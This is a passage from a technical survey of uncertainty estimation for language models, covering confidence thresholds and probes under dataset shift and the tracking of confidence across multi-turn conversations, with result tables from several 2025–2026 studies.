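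*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how much confident errors weaken semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. These misconceptions are common in ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how well semantic entropy works on unfamiliar subjects.

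Rewording the question can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of several equivalent wordings from those it gets wrong in all of them. In the first group, the median share of wordings with a right answer was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so the most common answer may still be wrong. In the second group, correctness does not vary, so its entropy is zero. Semantic entropy could still flag these errors if the wrong answers differ from one another, but not if they all agree.

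### Separating an open question from an unknown answer

Some recent methods estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, using more than the model's output distribution. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) combines an aleatoric estimate with an epistemic one based on how sensitive the output is to the model's parameters. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for predicting correct answers was 0.60 with the aleatoric estimate, 0.55 with the epistemic one and 0.63 with both. The gain from combining them is small compared with the standard deviations of these figures, which are up to 0.09. The aleatoric estimate did better than the epistemic one for two Llama models but worse for OLMo and Phi-4. On TriviaQA, P(True) had the highest AUROC, at 0.69.

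*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) instead examines the question before the answer, separating ambiguous questions from clear ones that allow many compatible answers, such as requests for advice or examples. It measures how much the possible intentions behind a question vary, and treats the question as ambiguous if this variation exceeds a cut-off fitted on validation data. "How was your weekend?" would count as clear and open, so a chatbot wouldn't need to ask what the user meant. But answers to a clear question can also vary because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and low variation in intentions doesn't rule that out.

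In real conversation, a good reply may also depend on what information the chatbot has about the user. When it's unclear whether someone eats meat, for instance, asking first may be better than suggesting a recipe right away. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, adapt their conversational strategy to this uncertainty. It compared conversations in five languages in which the user's preferences were established, uncertain or revised.

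All the models did best when the preferences were established. The fitted effects imply that the odds of a suitable strategy were about 88% lower when preferences were uncertain and 81% lower when the user had revised them. Closed models outperformed open ones by 4.2 percentage points with established preferences and 16.9 with uncertain ones. The models also chose acceptable strategies more often in a multiple-choice test than in their own replies, so they sometimes failed to apply a distinction they could make in the test.

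## Confidence thresholds and probes moved to new data (2025 and 2026)

Penha and Hauff chose to fine-tune their ranker on Microsoft's forum, so they knew that the Ubuntu chat was new to it. When a language model is trained on much of the web, its training text probably includes quiz questions, tenancy law and old Ubuntu chats, but outsiders can't check because most developers don't publish that text. Some inputs are certainly new to the model, such as news from after the training data ends or a company's private files, but for most questions it is hard to say how unfamiliar they are.

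Operators often add components built from data they know. One is a threshold, the level of uncertainty above which the system withholds a reply or adds a warning. Another is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Both require a set of questions with answers marked correct or incorrect, but users may ask about something else. The shift that researchers can measure is often the one between these questions and those the system receives in use.

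### A threshold set on one kind of question

Suppose the operator of a quiz chatbot wants to flag 90% of its wrong answers. On 1,000 marked quiz answers, a cut-off at an uncertainty of 0.3 does this. The operator then keeps the cut-off for 1,000 questions about tenancy law. These numbers are invented:

| | Quiz | Tenancy law |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 of 200 (90%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
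| Right answers flagged | 240 of 800 (30%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Wrong answers among those not flagged | 20 of 580 (3%) | 140 of 650 (22%) |

Recall, the share of wrong answers that the system flags, is 25 points below the target. The score may still rank answers as well as before. A lower cut-off might flag 90% of the wrong tenancy answers and 30% of the right ones, as on the quiz, but finding it requires tenancy answers that have been marked as right or wrong. Even then, 9% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, because the model makes more mistakes about tenancy law than on the quiz.

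Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured such gaps for 19 uncertainty scores on Llama-3-8B. They tested 16 of the scores on GPT-4o-mini, leaving out the three that need access to a model's internals. The questions came from TriviaQA, from Natural Questions (a second set of factual questions) and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The procedure had four steps:

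1. Compute the score for the model's answers to 500 marked questions from one dataset.
2. Choose a target recall and find a threshold that achieves it on these answers.
3. Apply the threshold to 1,000 test questions and measure the actual recall.
4. Repeat for every target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and average the absolute differences between target and actual recall.

The table gives this average error for Llama-3-8B. An error of 0.15 means that recall misses its target by 15 percentage points on average.

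| Score | TriviaQA, own threshold | TriviaQA, threshold from Natural Questions | TriviaQA, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, own threshold | GSM8K, threshold from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.102 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.088 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
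| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | 0.022 | 0.275 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.216 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.022 | 0.115 |
| LARS (trained) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.022 | 0.171 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.152 |

MARS is a likelihood score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for answering the question. Eccentricity compares the meanings of several sampled answers, and INSIDE compares the model's internal activations for them. LARS is a small network trained to score an answer from its words and token probabilities.

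Moving a threshold between two sets of factual questions did modest harm, but moving it between factual and mathematical questions roughly tripled the average error on TriviaQA and quadrupled it on GSM8K. Bakman and colleagues name MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity as the only scores with an error below 0.10 in every setting, but in their tables, a variant of Eccentricity that scores each answer separately also stays below 0.10.

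Thresholds on stated confidence missed their targets even without a shift, probably because models use only a few different confidence values. If a model assigns 95 to most of its answers, a threshold flags either all of those answers or none of them, so most recall levels can't be achieved.

Results for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA were less clear. The average error was 0.069 with TriviaQA's own thresholds, 0.067 with those from Natural Questions and 0.109 with those from mathematics. For 10 of the 16 scores, thresholds from Natural Questions worked better than TriviaQA's own. Chance may explain this, since only wrong answers count towards recall. If GPT-4o-mini got a fifth of the 500 questions wrong, each threshold was based on 100 answers, and sampling error alone would be about five percentage points at a target of 50%. A harder set of questions would reduce this error by producing more wrong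 answers.

The largest error in the study, 0.395, came from applying a threshold from TriviaQA to LARS scores for GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers. LARS was trained on examples from all three datasets, so a trained score can still need a separate threshold for each kind of question even when its training data included both.

A score can have a small recall error and still be useless. A program that gave every answer a random number between 0 and 1 would have almost no recall error, because flagging every answer above 0.1 would catch 90% of the wrong answers on any dataset. It would also flag 90% of the right answers, which recall doesn't measure. The absolute differences also don't show whether a threshold catches too few errors or too many, although catching too few is usually worse for users.

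### Earlier chat, typing errors and a demand for confidence

Bakman and colleagues then kept the same questions but changed the prompts. To imitate a chat, they put three earlier questions and answers, from either the same dataset or a different one, before each new question. In other tests, they changed one or two characters of the question or told the model to answer confidently and without hesitation.

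Here they measured how well each score ranked answers, using the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. It compares the area $A$ under a score's rejection curve with the areas for random and for perfect rejection:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for a misleading one. For model A, whose ten predictions served as an example for ECE and AUROC, average accuracy along the curve is 0.71. Random rejection gives 0.50 and perfect rejection gives 0.82, so the PRR is (0.71 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50), or about 0.65.

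Earlier chat did little or no harm to most scores, except one computed from the model's attention weights. Earlier questions of the same kind improved the probability-based scores for GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers. Typing errors also did little harm. The instruction to be confident did more harm, especially to GPT-4o-mini's probability-based scores, while scores based on agreement among sampled answers were less affected. For GPT-4o-mini, however, an automated search had picked the instruction that most damaged three of the scores, so the result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

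The chat test is reassuring only about new questions that are unrelated to the earlier ones and can be answered without them. It didn't cover turns like Ana's remark that her dough had an hour in a cold kitchen, which makes no sense without Ben's question. The test also measured only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on isolated questions still gives the same recall in the middle of a chat. One wrong character is also very mild damage compared with replacing half of all words, as Lee and colleagues did.

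### P(True) and trained probes

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "true" when it checks its own answer. Bakman and colleagues' prompt for this check contains the question, several sampled answers labelled as brainstormed ideas, and the answer being checked. Unlike stated confidence, the score can take any value between 0 and 1. It requires no training, but the operator needs access to token probabilities.

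A probe requires marked answers and access to the model's activations. SAPLMA, a method from 2023, is the standard example:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a person or a program marks the answers.
2. For each answer, the experimenter saves the activations of one layer, a list of several thousand numbers.
3. A small neural network learns to predict the mark from these numbers.
4. In use, the network reads the activations of each new answer and outputs a confidence.

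The last step adds almost no computation to a reply, whereas semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers. The calibrator that Mielke and colleagues trained for BlenderBot was a probe of this kind.

Later researchers disagreed about how well probes work on other data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the literature and found that no two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. More than half tested only one type of shift, and 46% didn't compare probes with a strong score that needs no training. That comparison matters because a probe that does worse than the model's own token probabilities isn't worth training.

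### ProbeDrift's five training conditions

Stacey and colleagues built a common test, ProbeDrift, and used it to train more than 2,000 probes. The test answers stay the same while the probe's training data changes. Every probe learns from 1,800 examples:

| Condition | Training data when the test is question answering | Training data when the test is summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | The test dataset's own training questions | The test dataset's own training texts |
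| Leave one out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both tasks | The same |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, a set of medical questions | SamSum, summaries of chat conversations |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets | 300 examples from each of six question datasets |
| One dataset, other task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

Three of the test datasets have short answers, about two words on average. The other three, two of them for summarisation, have answers of about 37 words. A program called AlignScore scored each output from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with a reference answer.

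These are the PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. SAPLMA here uses the middle layer's activations, averaged over all tokens of the answer. The last row is the plain likelihood of the answer, which is the same in every condition because it needs no training data.

| Probe's training data | Short answers, Llama: SAPLMA | Short answers, Llama: average of seven probes | Short answers, Gemma: SAPLMA | Long answers, Llama: SAPLMA | Long answers, Gemma: SAPLMA |
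|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Leave one out | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No probe, answer likelihood | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers from Llama, SAPLMA lost 27% of its PRR in the mildest shift and between 44 and 59% in the other three. The average probe lost more than half of its PRR even in the mildest shift. Plain likelihood beat every purely trained probe under every shift. One method that combined a probe with likelihood scored slightly higher than plain likelihood for Llama in the leave-one-out test (0.59 against 0.57), but its score fell to −0.14 when MedQUAD was its only training data.

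Stacey and colleagues order the conditions by increasing distance from the test data, but the results don't follow that order. Probes tested on short factual answers did worse when trained on medical questions than when trained on news and chat summaries, even though the medical questions were nominally the same task, question answering. Explanations of illnesses may have less in common with two-word answers than that label suggests. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions mix changes in task, subject, difficulty, variety and answer length. The experiment therefore shows clearly that probes lose accuracy on other data, but not which kind of difference causes the loss.

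The scores also vary somewhat between runs. For SAPLMA on a smaller selection of three datasets, the main run gave 0.36 in the leave-one-out condition and 0.30 with several datasets from the other task, while the averages over five runs were 0.31 and 0.22. The published losses may therefore be slightly too small, and differences of a few hundredths between probes mean little.

### Why a good probe fails elsewhere

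Stacey and colleagues found that simple linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, even on datasets where probes trained on other data failed. The activations therefore contain information about correctness for each dataset, but the relation between particular activation values and correctness changes from one dataset to the next. A probe trained on quiz answers learns a relation that may not hold for other data.

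Several design choices that hardly matter on familiar data matter a great deal on new data, so an engineer who compared probes only on familiar data could easily pick the wrong one. Averaged over both models, a probe that read only the answer's last token reached a PRR of 0.57 on familiar data, compared with 0.58 for one that averaged over all answer tokens. When trained on data from the other task, the two scored 0.09 and 0.25. The choice of layer had a similar effect. On Llama's short answers, SAPLMA scored 0.54 with the last layer and 0.63 with the middle one on familiar data, but −0.14 and 0.35 when trained on several datasets from the other task.

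More elaborate networks didn't help, and four times as much training data raised the PRR by only a few hundredths.

Results for long answers depend heavily on how the answers are marked. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of AlignScore to mark answers to biomedical questions, in both training and testing, SAPLMA's PRR rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on familiar data, from 0.04 to 0.31 in the leave-one-out condition, and from 0.19 to 0.46 with data from the other task. But when GPT-5 marked the training answers and AlignScore the test answers, PRR was −0.08 even on familiar data. The two markers evidently apply different standards. AlignScore gave low marks to a group of answers that said only yes or no, so a probe trained on its marks could succeed partly by recognising bare answers. The near-zero results for long answers in the table above are therefore partly due to AlignScore's marking,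 though PRR still falls under shift with GPT-5, the better marker.

Stacey and colleagues also tried to keep the probe's advantage where it has one. Their hybrid method measures how far a new answer's activations are from the training data and ranks this distance among those of the training examples. If $R$ is the rank as a fraction from 0 to 1, the weight on plain likelihood is

$$w = \min(R + 0.5,\ 1),$$

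and the probe gets the rest. An answer very close to the training data gives both scores equal weight, one at the 30th percentile gives likelihood 80%, and anything beyond the median uses likelihood alone. On short answers from Llama, the hybrid reached 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 in the leave-one-out condition, and exactly the likelihood's 0.57 in the other three. It works by giving up on the probe, so it does badly on long answers, where likelihood is no use. It also ranks the scores of a whole test set before combining them, and a live chatbot would need a stored set of past answers for that.

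### Two methods tested by their inventors

If a probe fails because it has learned too much about one dataset, fitting fewer numbers may help. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, did this for questions about a supplied text. They start from the same split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues, applied to one token at a time, and replace the unknown true distribution with that of the same model given the best possible prompt. If $h$ is the model's last-layer vector and $h^*$ the vector it would have with that prompt, then

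$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert,$$

where $W$ is the matrix that turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

Nobody knows $h^*$, so they assume the gap consists mainly of three features: reliance on the supplied text, comprehension of it, and honesty. For honesty, they run the same answers through the model with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to lie, then take the main direction in which the activations differ. They find the other two directions similarly. They then fit one weight per feature so that the combined score predicts correctness on 256 marked answers.

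The mathematics motivates the method but doesn't justify the choice of these three features. A large upper bound also doesn't prove that the uncertainty is large. The resulting probe has three inputs, while the usual SAPLMA network has more than a million weights.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* trained both feature gaps and SAPLMA on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The datasets contain questions about scientific papers (Qasper), facts spread over several encyclopedia passages (HotpotQA) and long stories (NarrativeQA). The paper reports that feature gaps kept more of their accuracy than SAPLMA on the new datasets. This is plausible because the method has little to learn, but the transfer test compared only these two methods, so it doesn't show whether feature gaps transfer better than a score that needs no training. Without a change of dataset, the PRRs with Llama-3.1-8B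 were 0.649 for feature gaps and 0.599 for SAPLMA on Qasper, 0.666 and 0.530 on HotpotQA, and 0.597 and 0.473 on NarrativeQA. SAR, an untrained score based on sampled answers, also reached 0.597 on NarrativeQA.

The method's one clear failure was with a Mistral model on NarrativeQA, where it scored 0.385 and SAPLMA scored 0.538. Its developers attribute this to story length, since 13% of the stories were too long for the model. But SAPLMA used the same model's activations for the same stories, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

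The second method needs no marked answers. SeSE, which Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, propose as an extension of semantic entropy, samples ten answers and measures how strongly each one implies each of the others. It then arranges the answers in nested groups, so that "by train" and "by night train" can share a larger group without counting as identical, and computes an entropy over the whole tree. These are the average AUROCs on five datasets with short answers:

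| | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 70 billion | Qwen-3, 4 billion | Qwen-3, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SeSE | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

SeSE did best on average with every model, and the trained classifier was among the weaker methods. But that classifier used the final layer, which Stacey and colleagues found to be a poor choice. Both papers also compare a method they introduce with competing ones, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully.

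### Do untrained scores transfer better?

The claim is well supported for ranking short answers. In ProbeDrift, plain likelihood beat trained probes in almost every condition with a shift, for two models and without extra computation. Likelihood needs no training data of its own, so a bad choice of training data can't affect its result.

This advantage ends when the operator has to choose a cut-off. In Bakman and colleagues' threshold test on Llama-3-8B, the most and least stable scores were both untrained. When a threshold set on TriviaQA was applied to mathematics answers, the recall error was 0.064 for Eccentricity, 0.260 for P(True) and 0.275 for INSIDE, against 0.115 for the trained SAPLMA. Yet P(True) ranked answers fairly well in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A score can rank answers well within each dataset but have a different typical value on each, in which case a fixed threshold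 fails.

The claim also fails for long answers if the score covers the whole reply. Plain likelihood was at or below chance in ProbeDrift, and Stacey and colleagues report that other untrained scores did about as badly. Results are better when a program first breaks a reply into separate claims. Zhao and colleagues did this with replies from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash about people and things in Wikipedia. A sample-counting form of semantic entropy distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, and SeSE did so with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86.

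The accuracy an operator loses by not training a probe depends on the model and the task. On familiar short answers in ProbeDrift, SAPLMA beat likelihood by 0.06 with Llama but trailed it by 0.06 with Gemma. The loss could be much larger in the feature-gap study, where SAPLMA was trained on only 256 marked answers. With a Qwen model, SAPLMA's PRR was 0.591 on Qasper, compared with 0.451 for SAR, and 0.579 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.365. SAR was slightly better on NarrativeQA. On ProbeDrift's long answers, an operator who doesn't train a probe loses the whole signal, but only if training data from the same source is available.

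Operators therefore have little reason to train a probe if their system gives short factual answers and their users' questions are hard to predict, but they may have good reason to train one if users keep asking the same kind of question about the same documents.

### From single questions to conversations

Most of these tests use single questions with known answers, and none of the four studies used logs of real conversations. The closest test is ProbeDrift's use of CoQA, a dataset in which people ask a series of questions about a passage. SAPLMA's PRR for Llama on CoQA was 0.52 after training on CoQA itself, 0.32 in the leave-one-out condition, 0.03 after training on medical questions, 0.33 after training on several summarisation datasets and 0.27 after training on chat summaries alone. The losses resemble those on the other short-answer datasets, which suggests that a series of questions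 doesn't by itself make probes more or less robust. But CoQA's answers are two or three words long and come from the passage, so they have little in common with chat.

Chatbot replies are usually longer, which puts them closer to the cases where these methods did worst. Bakman and colleagues adapted their 19 scores to long replies. The best approach splits a reply into claims, has the model write several questions that each claim would answer, and then has it answer those questions again. For each question, the claim is scored as highly uncertain if the new answer disagrees with it, and otherwise gets the new answer's score. The results are averaged over the questions. This worked better than scoring the claims directly, but clearly worse than the same scores work on short questions. It also takes many extra calls to the model for every reply.

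These studies give operators reason not to assume that a threshold or probe developed on single questions will work in conversation. Switching from quiz questions to school mathematics changed recall by 15 points on average, and a chat differs from a quiz in more ways than school mathematics does. The size of the error in conversation is unknown, and it could change over the course of a conversation. The tests don't apply to small talk, because recall and PRR both need replies that someone can mark as right or wrong.

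The obvious remedy is to label a sample of the system's own replies as right or wrong and set the threshold on those. The precision of that threshold is limited by the number of errors in the sample. If 5% of replies are wrong, finding about 100 errors means checking 2,000 replies, and the recall of a threshold set to catch 90% of errors would still have a standard error of about three percentage points.

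## Confidence as information arrives turn by turn (2026)

In a conversation, information often comes in pieces. Ana first wrote only that her bread was flat and mentioned the cold kitchen in her second message, so a chatbot should be more confident in its diagnosis after that message. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models conversations in which each turn adds a clue, and recorded each model's answer and confidence at every turn.

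### Guessing games and quiz questions

Two of the four datasets are guessing games. In 20Q, the model must identify a secret thing, such as a television, from answers to yes-or-no questions. In GUESS, it must name a city from answers to open-ended questions about features such as its continent and climate.

When two language models play a guessing game, some questions yield no useful information, so there is no reason to expect confidence to rise after them. Zhang and colleagues therefore told one model, the Hinter, the secret and had it give a useful clue at each turn. A second model, the Guesser, gave its best guess and reported whether other answers still fitted the clues. The game ended when the Guesser was right and reported that no other answer fitted. Without the second condition, a game could end on a lucky guess. For example, Bogor in Indonesia fits the clues "Asia", "inland", "tropical"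 and "Southeast Asia", but so do many other cities.

The researchers discarded games that never reached this point, which left 1,848 turns covering 226 secrets in 20Q and 1,625 turns covering 223 cities in GUESS. The models under test read the finished conversation up to each turn and guessed, rather than playing the games themselves, so they all saw the same clues.

The other two datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, contain quiz questions whose clues go from obscure to obvious. One GRACE question, whose answer is John Coltrane, starts with a clue about a jazz arrangement of Stravinsky and ends with one about the saxophonist who recorded *Giant Steps*. Each question has only one right answer throughout, but the early clues make it hard to find. TrickMe's question writers also chose clues that would make a computer confidently give wrong answers.

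All these conversations are tidier than real ones. Real users may change the subject, correct an earlier statement or never supply the decisive fact. The filter also removed every guessing game that didn't reach an answer.

### Matching accuracy and rising with information

Zhang and colleagues say a good confidence signal should match accuracy at every stage of a conversation and rise as clues accumulate.

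For the first, they divide each turn's number by the length of its conversation, so that turn 2 of 4 and turn 4 of 8 both have position 0.5. They sort the turns into $B$ bins by position and compute

$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b|,$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the average accuracy and confidence in bin $b$.

For the second, they use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation. If confidence is higher at the later turn in $C$ pairs and lower in $D$ pairs, a conversation of $L$ turns has

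$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{L(L-1)/2}.$$

A value of 1 means that confidence rises at every turn, and −1 that it always falls. Here is an invented game of five turns:

| Turn | Clue | Guess | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made by people | Chair ✗ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Usually indoors | Chair ✗ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Common in living rooms | Television ✓ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Larger than a book | Television ✓ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
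| 5 | Shows moving pictures | Television ✓ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With one bin per turn, InfoECE is the average gap, 1.8/5 = 0.36. Of the ten pairs of turns, only turns 2 and 3 show a fall, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A model that reported 0.9 at every turn would have an InfoECE of 0.42 and a tau of 0, because ties count for nothing. (In the experiment, each bin averages many conversations, so its accuracy can take values between 0 and 1.)

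InfoECE groups predictions by their position in the conversation, whereas ordinary ECE groups them by confidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence at the same position can therefore cancel in InfoECE. Suppose that halfway through two games, a model has 0.9 confidence in a wrong guess in one and 0.1 confidence in a right guess in the other. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so InfoECE is zero. Ordinary ECE puts the two guesses in separate bins and gives 0.9.

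A low InfoECE doesn't show that confidence distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones. A program that ignored the clues and reported the average accuracy at each position would have an InfoECE of zero, and its tau would be 1 as long as accuracy rose from one position to the next. (It would need the conversation's length in advance, which a live system doesn't have.) It is safer to compute ordinary ECE separately at each turn, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does in its study of misleading user messages.

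Requiring confidence to always rise is also too strict. Suppose the clues so far leave a 60% chance that the secret is a cat, 20% that it is a goldfish and 20% that it is a guppy. If the next clue is that it lives in water, the best guess has only a 50% chance of being right, so confidence should fall. If the next clue is that it doesn't live in water, confidence should rise to 100%. Weighted by how likely each clue is, the average is 80%, so a perfect reasoner becomes more confident on average but not in every game.

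### Asking whether the clues are sufficient

Zhang and colleagues compared five measures of confidence. Four were already in use: a number stated immediately, a number stated after written reasoning, self-consistency and P(True).

The fifth measure, P(Sufficient), is new in this paper. The model reads the clues and its answer, then chooses between (A) the information is enough to conclude exactly this answer and (B) it is not. The confidence is the probability of A. A lucky guess of Bogor should therefore score low while other cities still fit the clues.

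However, an answer can be probable even when the evidence is insufficient to establish it. If the clues make a television 80% likely and a radio 20% likely, a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would give "television" a P(Sufficient) near zero. The guessing games favour the method because each one ended when the Guesser considered the answer unique, which is nearly what P(Sufficient) measures.

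The table gives InfoECE in percentage points, first for 20Q and then for GUESS:

| | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 70 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 67.8 / 74.9 | 59.6 / 65.5 | 58.1 / 48.7 | 47.9 / 67.0 |
| Stated after reasoning | 63.8 / 70.3 | 58.4 / 70.2 | 64.9 / 71.8 | 51.4 / 64.6 |
| Self-consistency | 18.1 / 38.1 | 33.0 / 56.9 | 45.4 / 50.5 | 45.7 / 68.9 |
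| P(True) | 69.0 / 67.1 | 67.8 / 80.0 | 46.7 / 37.9 | 42.1 / 57.6 |
| P(Sufficient) | 41.1 / 35.2 | 13.1 / 5.3 | 36.6 / 26.6 | 45.9 / 28.3 |
| *Average accuracy* | 25.0 / 14.5 | 33.9 / 18.6 | 25.2 / 12.9 | 32.4 / 16.1 |

Most of these errors are large. On 20Q, the small Llama model was right a quarter of the time, though its stated confidence was about 90%. P(Sufficient) did best in six of the eight guessing-game combinations, but self-consistency was far better for that Llama model on 20Q, and P(True) was slightly better for the large Qwen model. On the quiz questions, P(Sufficient) had the lowest error in only three of eight combinations.

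Because accuracy on GUESS is low, a program that always reported zero confidence would get a respectable score: an InfoECE of about 13 to 19 points, close to the average accuracy. Only P(Sufficient) with the large Llama model does better.

Some of the published quiz results must be wrong. For the large Llama model on GRACE, the reported InfoECE for stated confidence after reasoning is 96.0, and the average accuracy is 48.3%. But even a model that was always 100% confident would be only about 52 points too confident on average.

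P(Sufficient) rose most steadily, as measured by tau, in seven of the eight tests of the Llama models but in only one of eight for Qwen. In Qwen's other seven tests, one of the two forms of stated confidence had the highest tau. Qwen's stated confidence still had an InfoECE above 40 on every dataset. It moved in the right direction but started much too high.

Zhang and colleagues also measured confidence in the true answer, regardless of the model's guess. On this measure, tau for P(Sufficient) was between 0.65 and 0.94. They report an improvement for all methods, but tau for the large Llama model's stated confidence on GUESS fell from 0.17 to −0.11. A live system can't use this measure because it doesn't know the true answer.

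### Turns that add nothing

Confidence could rise simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with a placebo, a question whose answer gives nothing away, such as whether the city has roads or whether the secret thing "is what it is". They compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo and after the real clue. Their published figures give these average changes over the four models, in percentage points:

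| | 20Q, placebo | 20Q, real clue | GUESS, placebo | GUESS, real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Stated after reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Self-consistency | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

In both games, P(Sufficient) has the largest difference between the effect of a real clue and the effect of a placebo. On GUESS, P(True) partly rises with the length of the conversation. For the small Llama model, a placebo raised P(True) by 11.8 points and a real clue raised it by 9.7.

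Zhang and colleagues consider it a strength of P(Sufficient) that it often falls after a placebo, a turn that adds no useful information. But they also state that a placebo should change confidence very little, which is the better standard, because learning that a city has roads doesn't weaken the earlier evidence. For the large Llama model on GUESS, one placebo turn cut P(Sufficient) from 14.3% to 3.0%. An irrelevant remark from a user could therefore lower a chatbot's confidence in an answer for no good reason.

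The large Qwen model's P(Sufficient) on GUESS fell by 11.8 points after a placebo and by 13.0 after a real clue. This is hard to reconcile with its tau of 0.84 on the same dataset, the highest in the main results.

### The same clues in one summary

Zhang and colleagues then had a model condense the clues up to each turn into a sentence or two. Accuracy on 20Q hardly changed, going from 25.0% to 27.2% for the small Llama model and from 33.9% to 32.3% for the large one. But P(Sufficient) fell sharply, from 63.1% to 13.2% for the small Qwen model and from 34.8% to 15.3% for the large Llama model. Condensing the conversation changed P(Sufficient) far more than a typical new clue did, so software that summarises long chats would change the confidence scores even if the answers stayed the same.

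The paper concludes that summaries improve the calibration of P(Sufficient) for large models and worsen it for small ones. For Llama, however, this comparison seems to swap the labels of the two model sizes. It lists an InfoECE of 40.3 on 20Q for the large model before summarising, but the main results list 13.1 for the large model and 41.1 for the small one. The confidence figures also support the main results, since 34.8% is close to the large model's accuracy of 33.9% and 15.3% is far below its accuracy with summaries. Summaries therefore probably worsened calibration for the large Llama model and improved it for the small one.

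### Later results on newer models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues have since tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8. They measure the probability that a model chooses to answer instead of asking for more information. This measure is closely related to P(Sufficient) but does not require an answer first.

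Before training, this confidence rose with each useful paragraph even when the model still couldn't answer. On questions that need three facts in sequence, it reached 0.71 after two facts, when the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. One question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. With paragraphs that identified the Dutch and New Zealand but gave no date, Qwen3.5-9B had a confidence of 0.98 and got none of ten sampled answers right. With the date added, it got three of ten right and its confidence was 0.96. Kendall's tau would count most of the rise in the model's favor, although it came before any success.

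After training on varied evidence, the same model's confidence was 0.16 without the date and 0.34 with it. To see whether such training carries over, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one set of medical cases and tested it on another. In MIMIC, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases, and in MedQA it names a diagnosis freely, which it gets right much less often. The cells give the Brier score and then AUROC:

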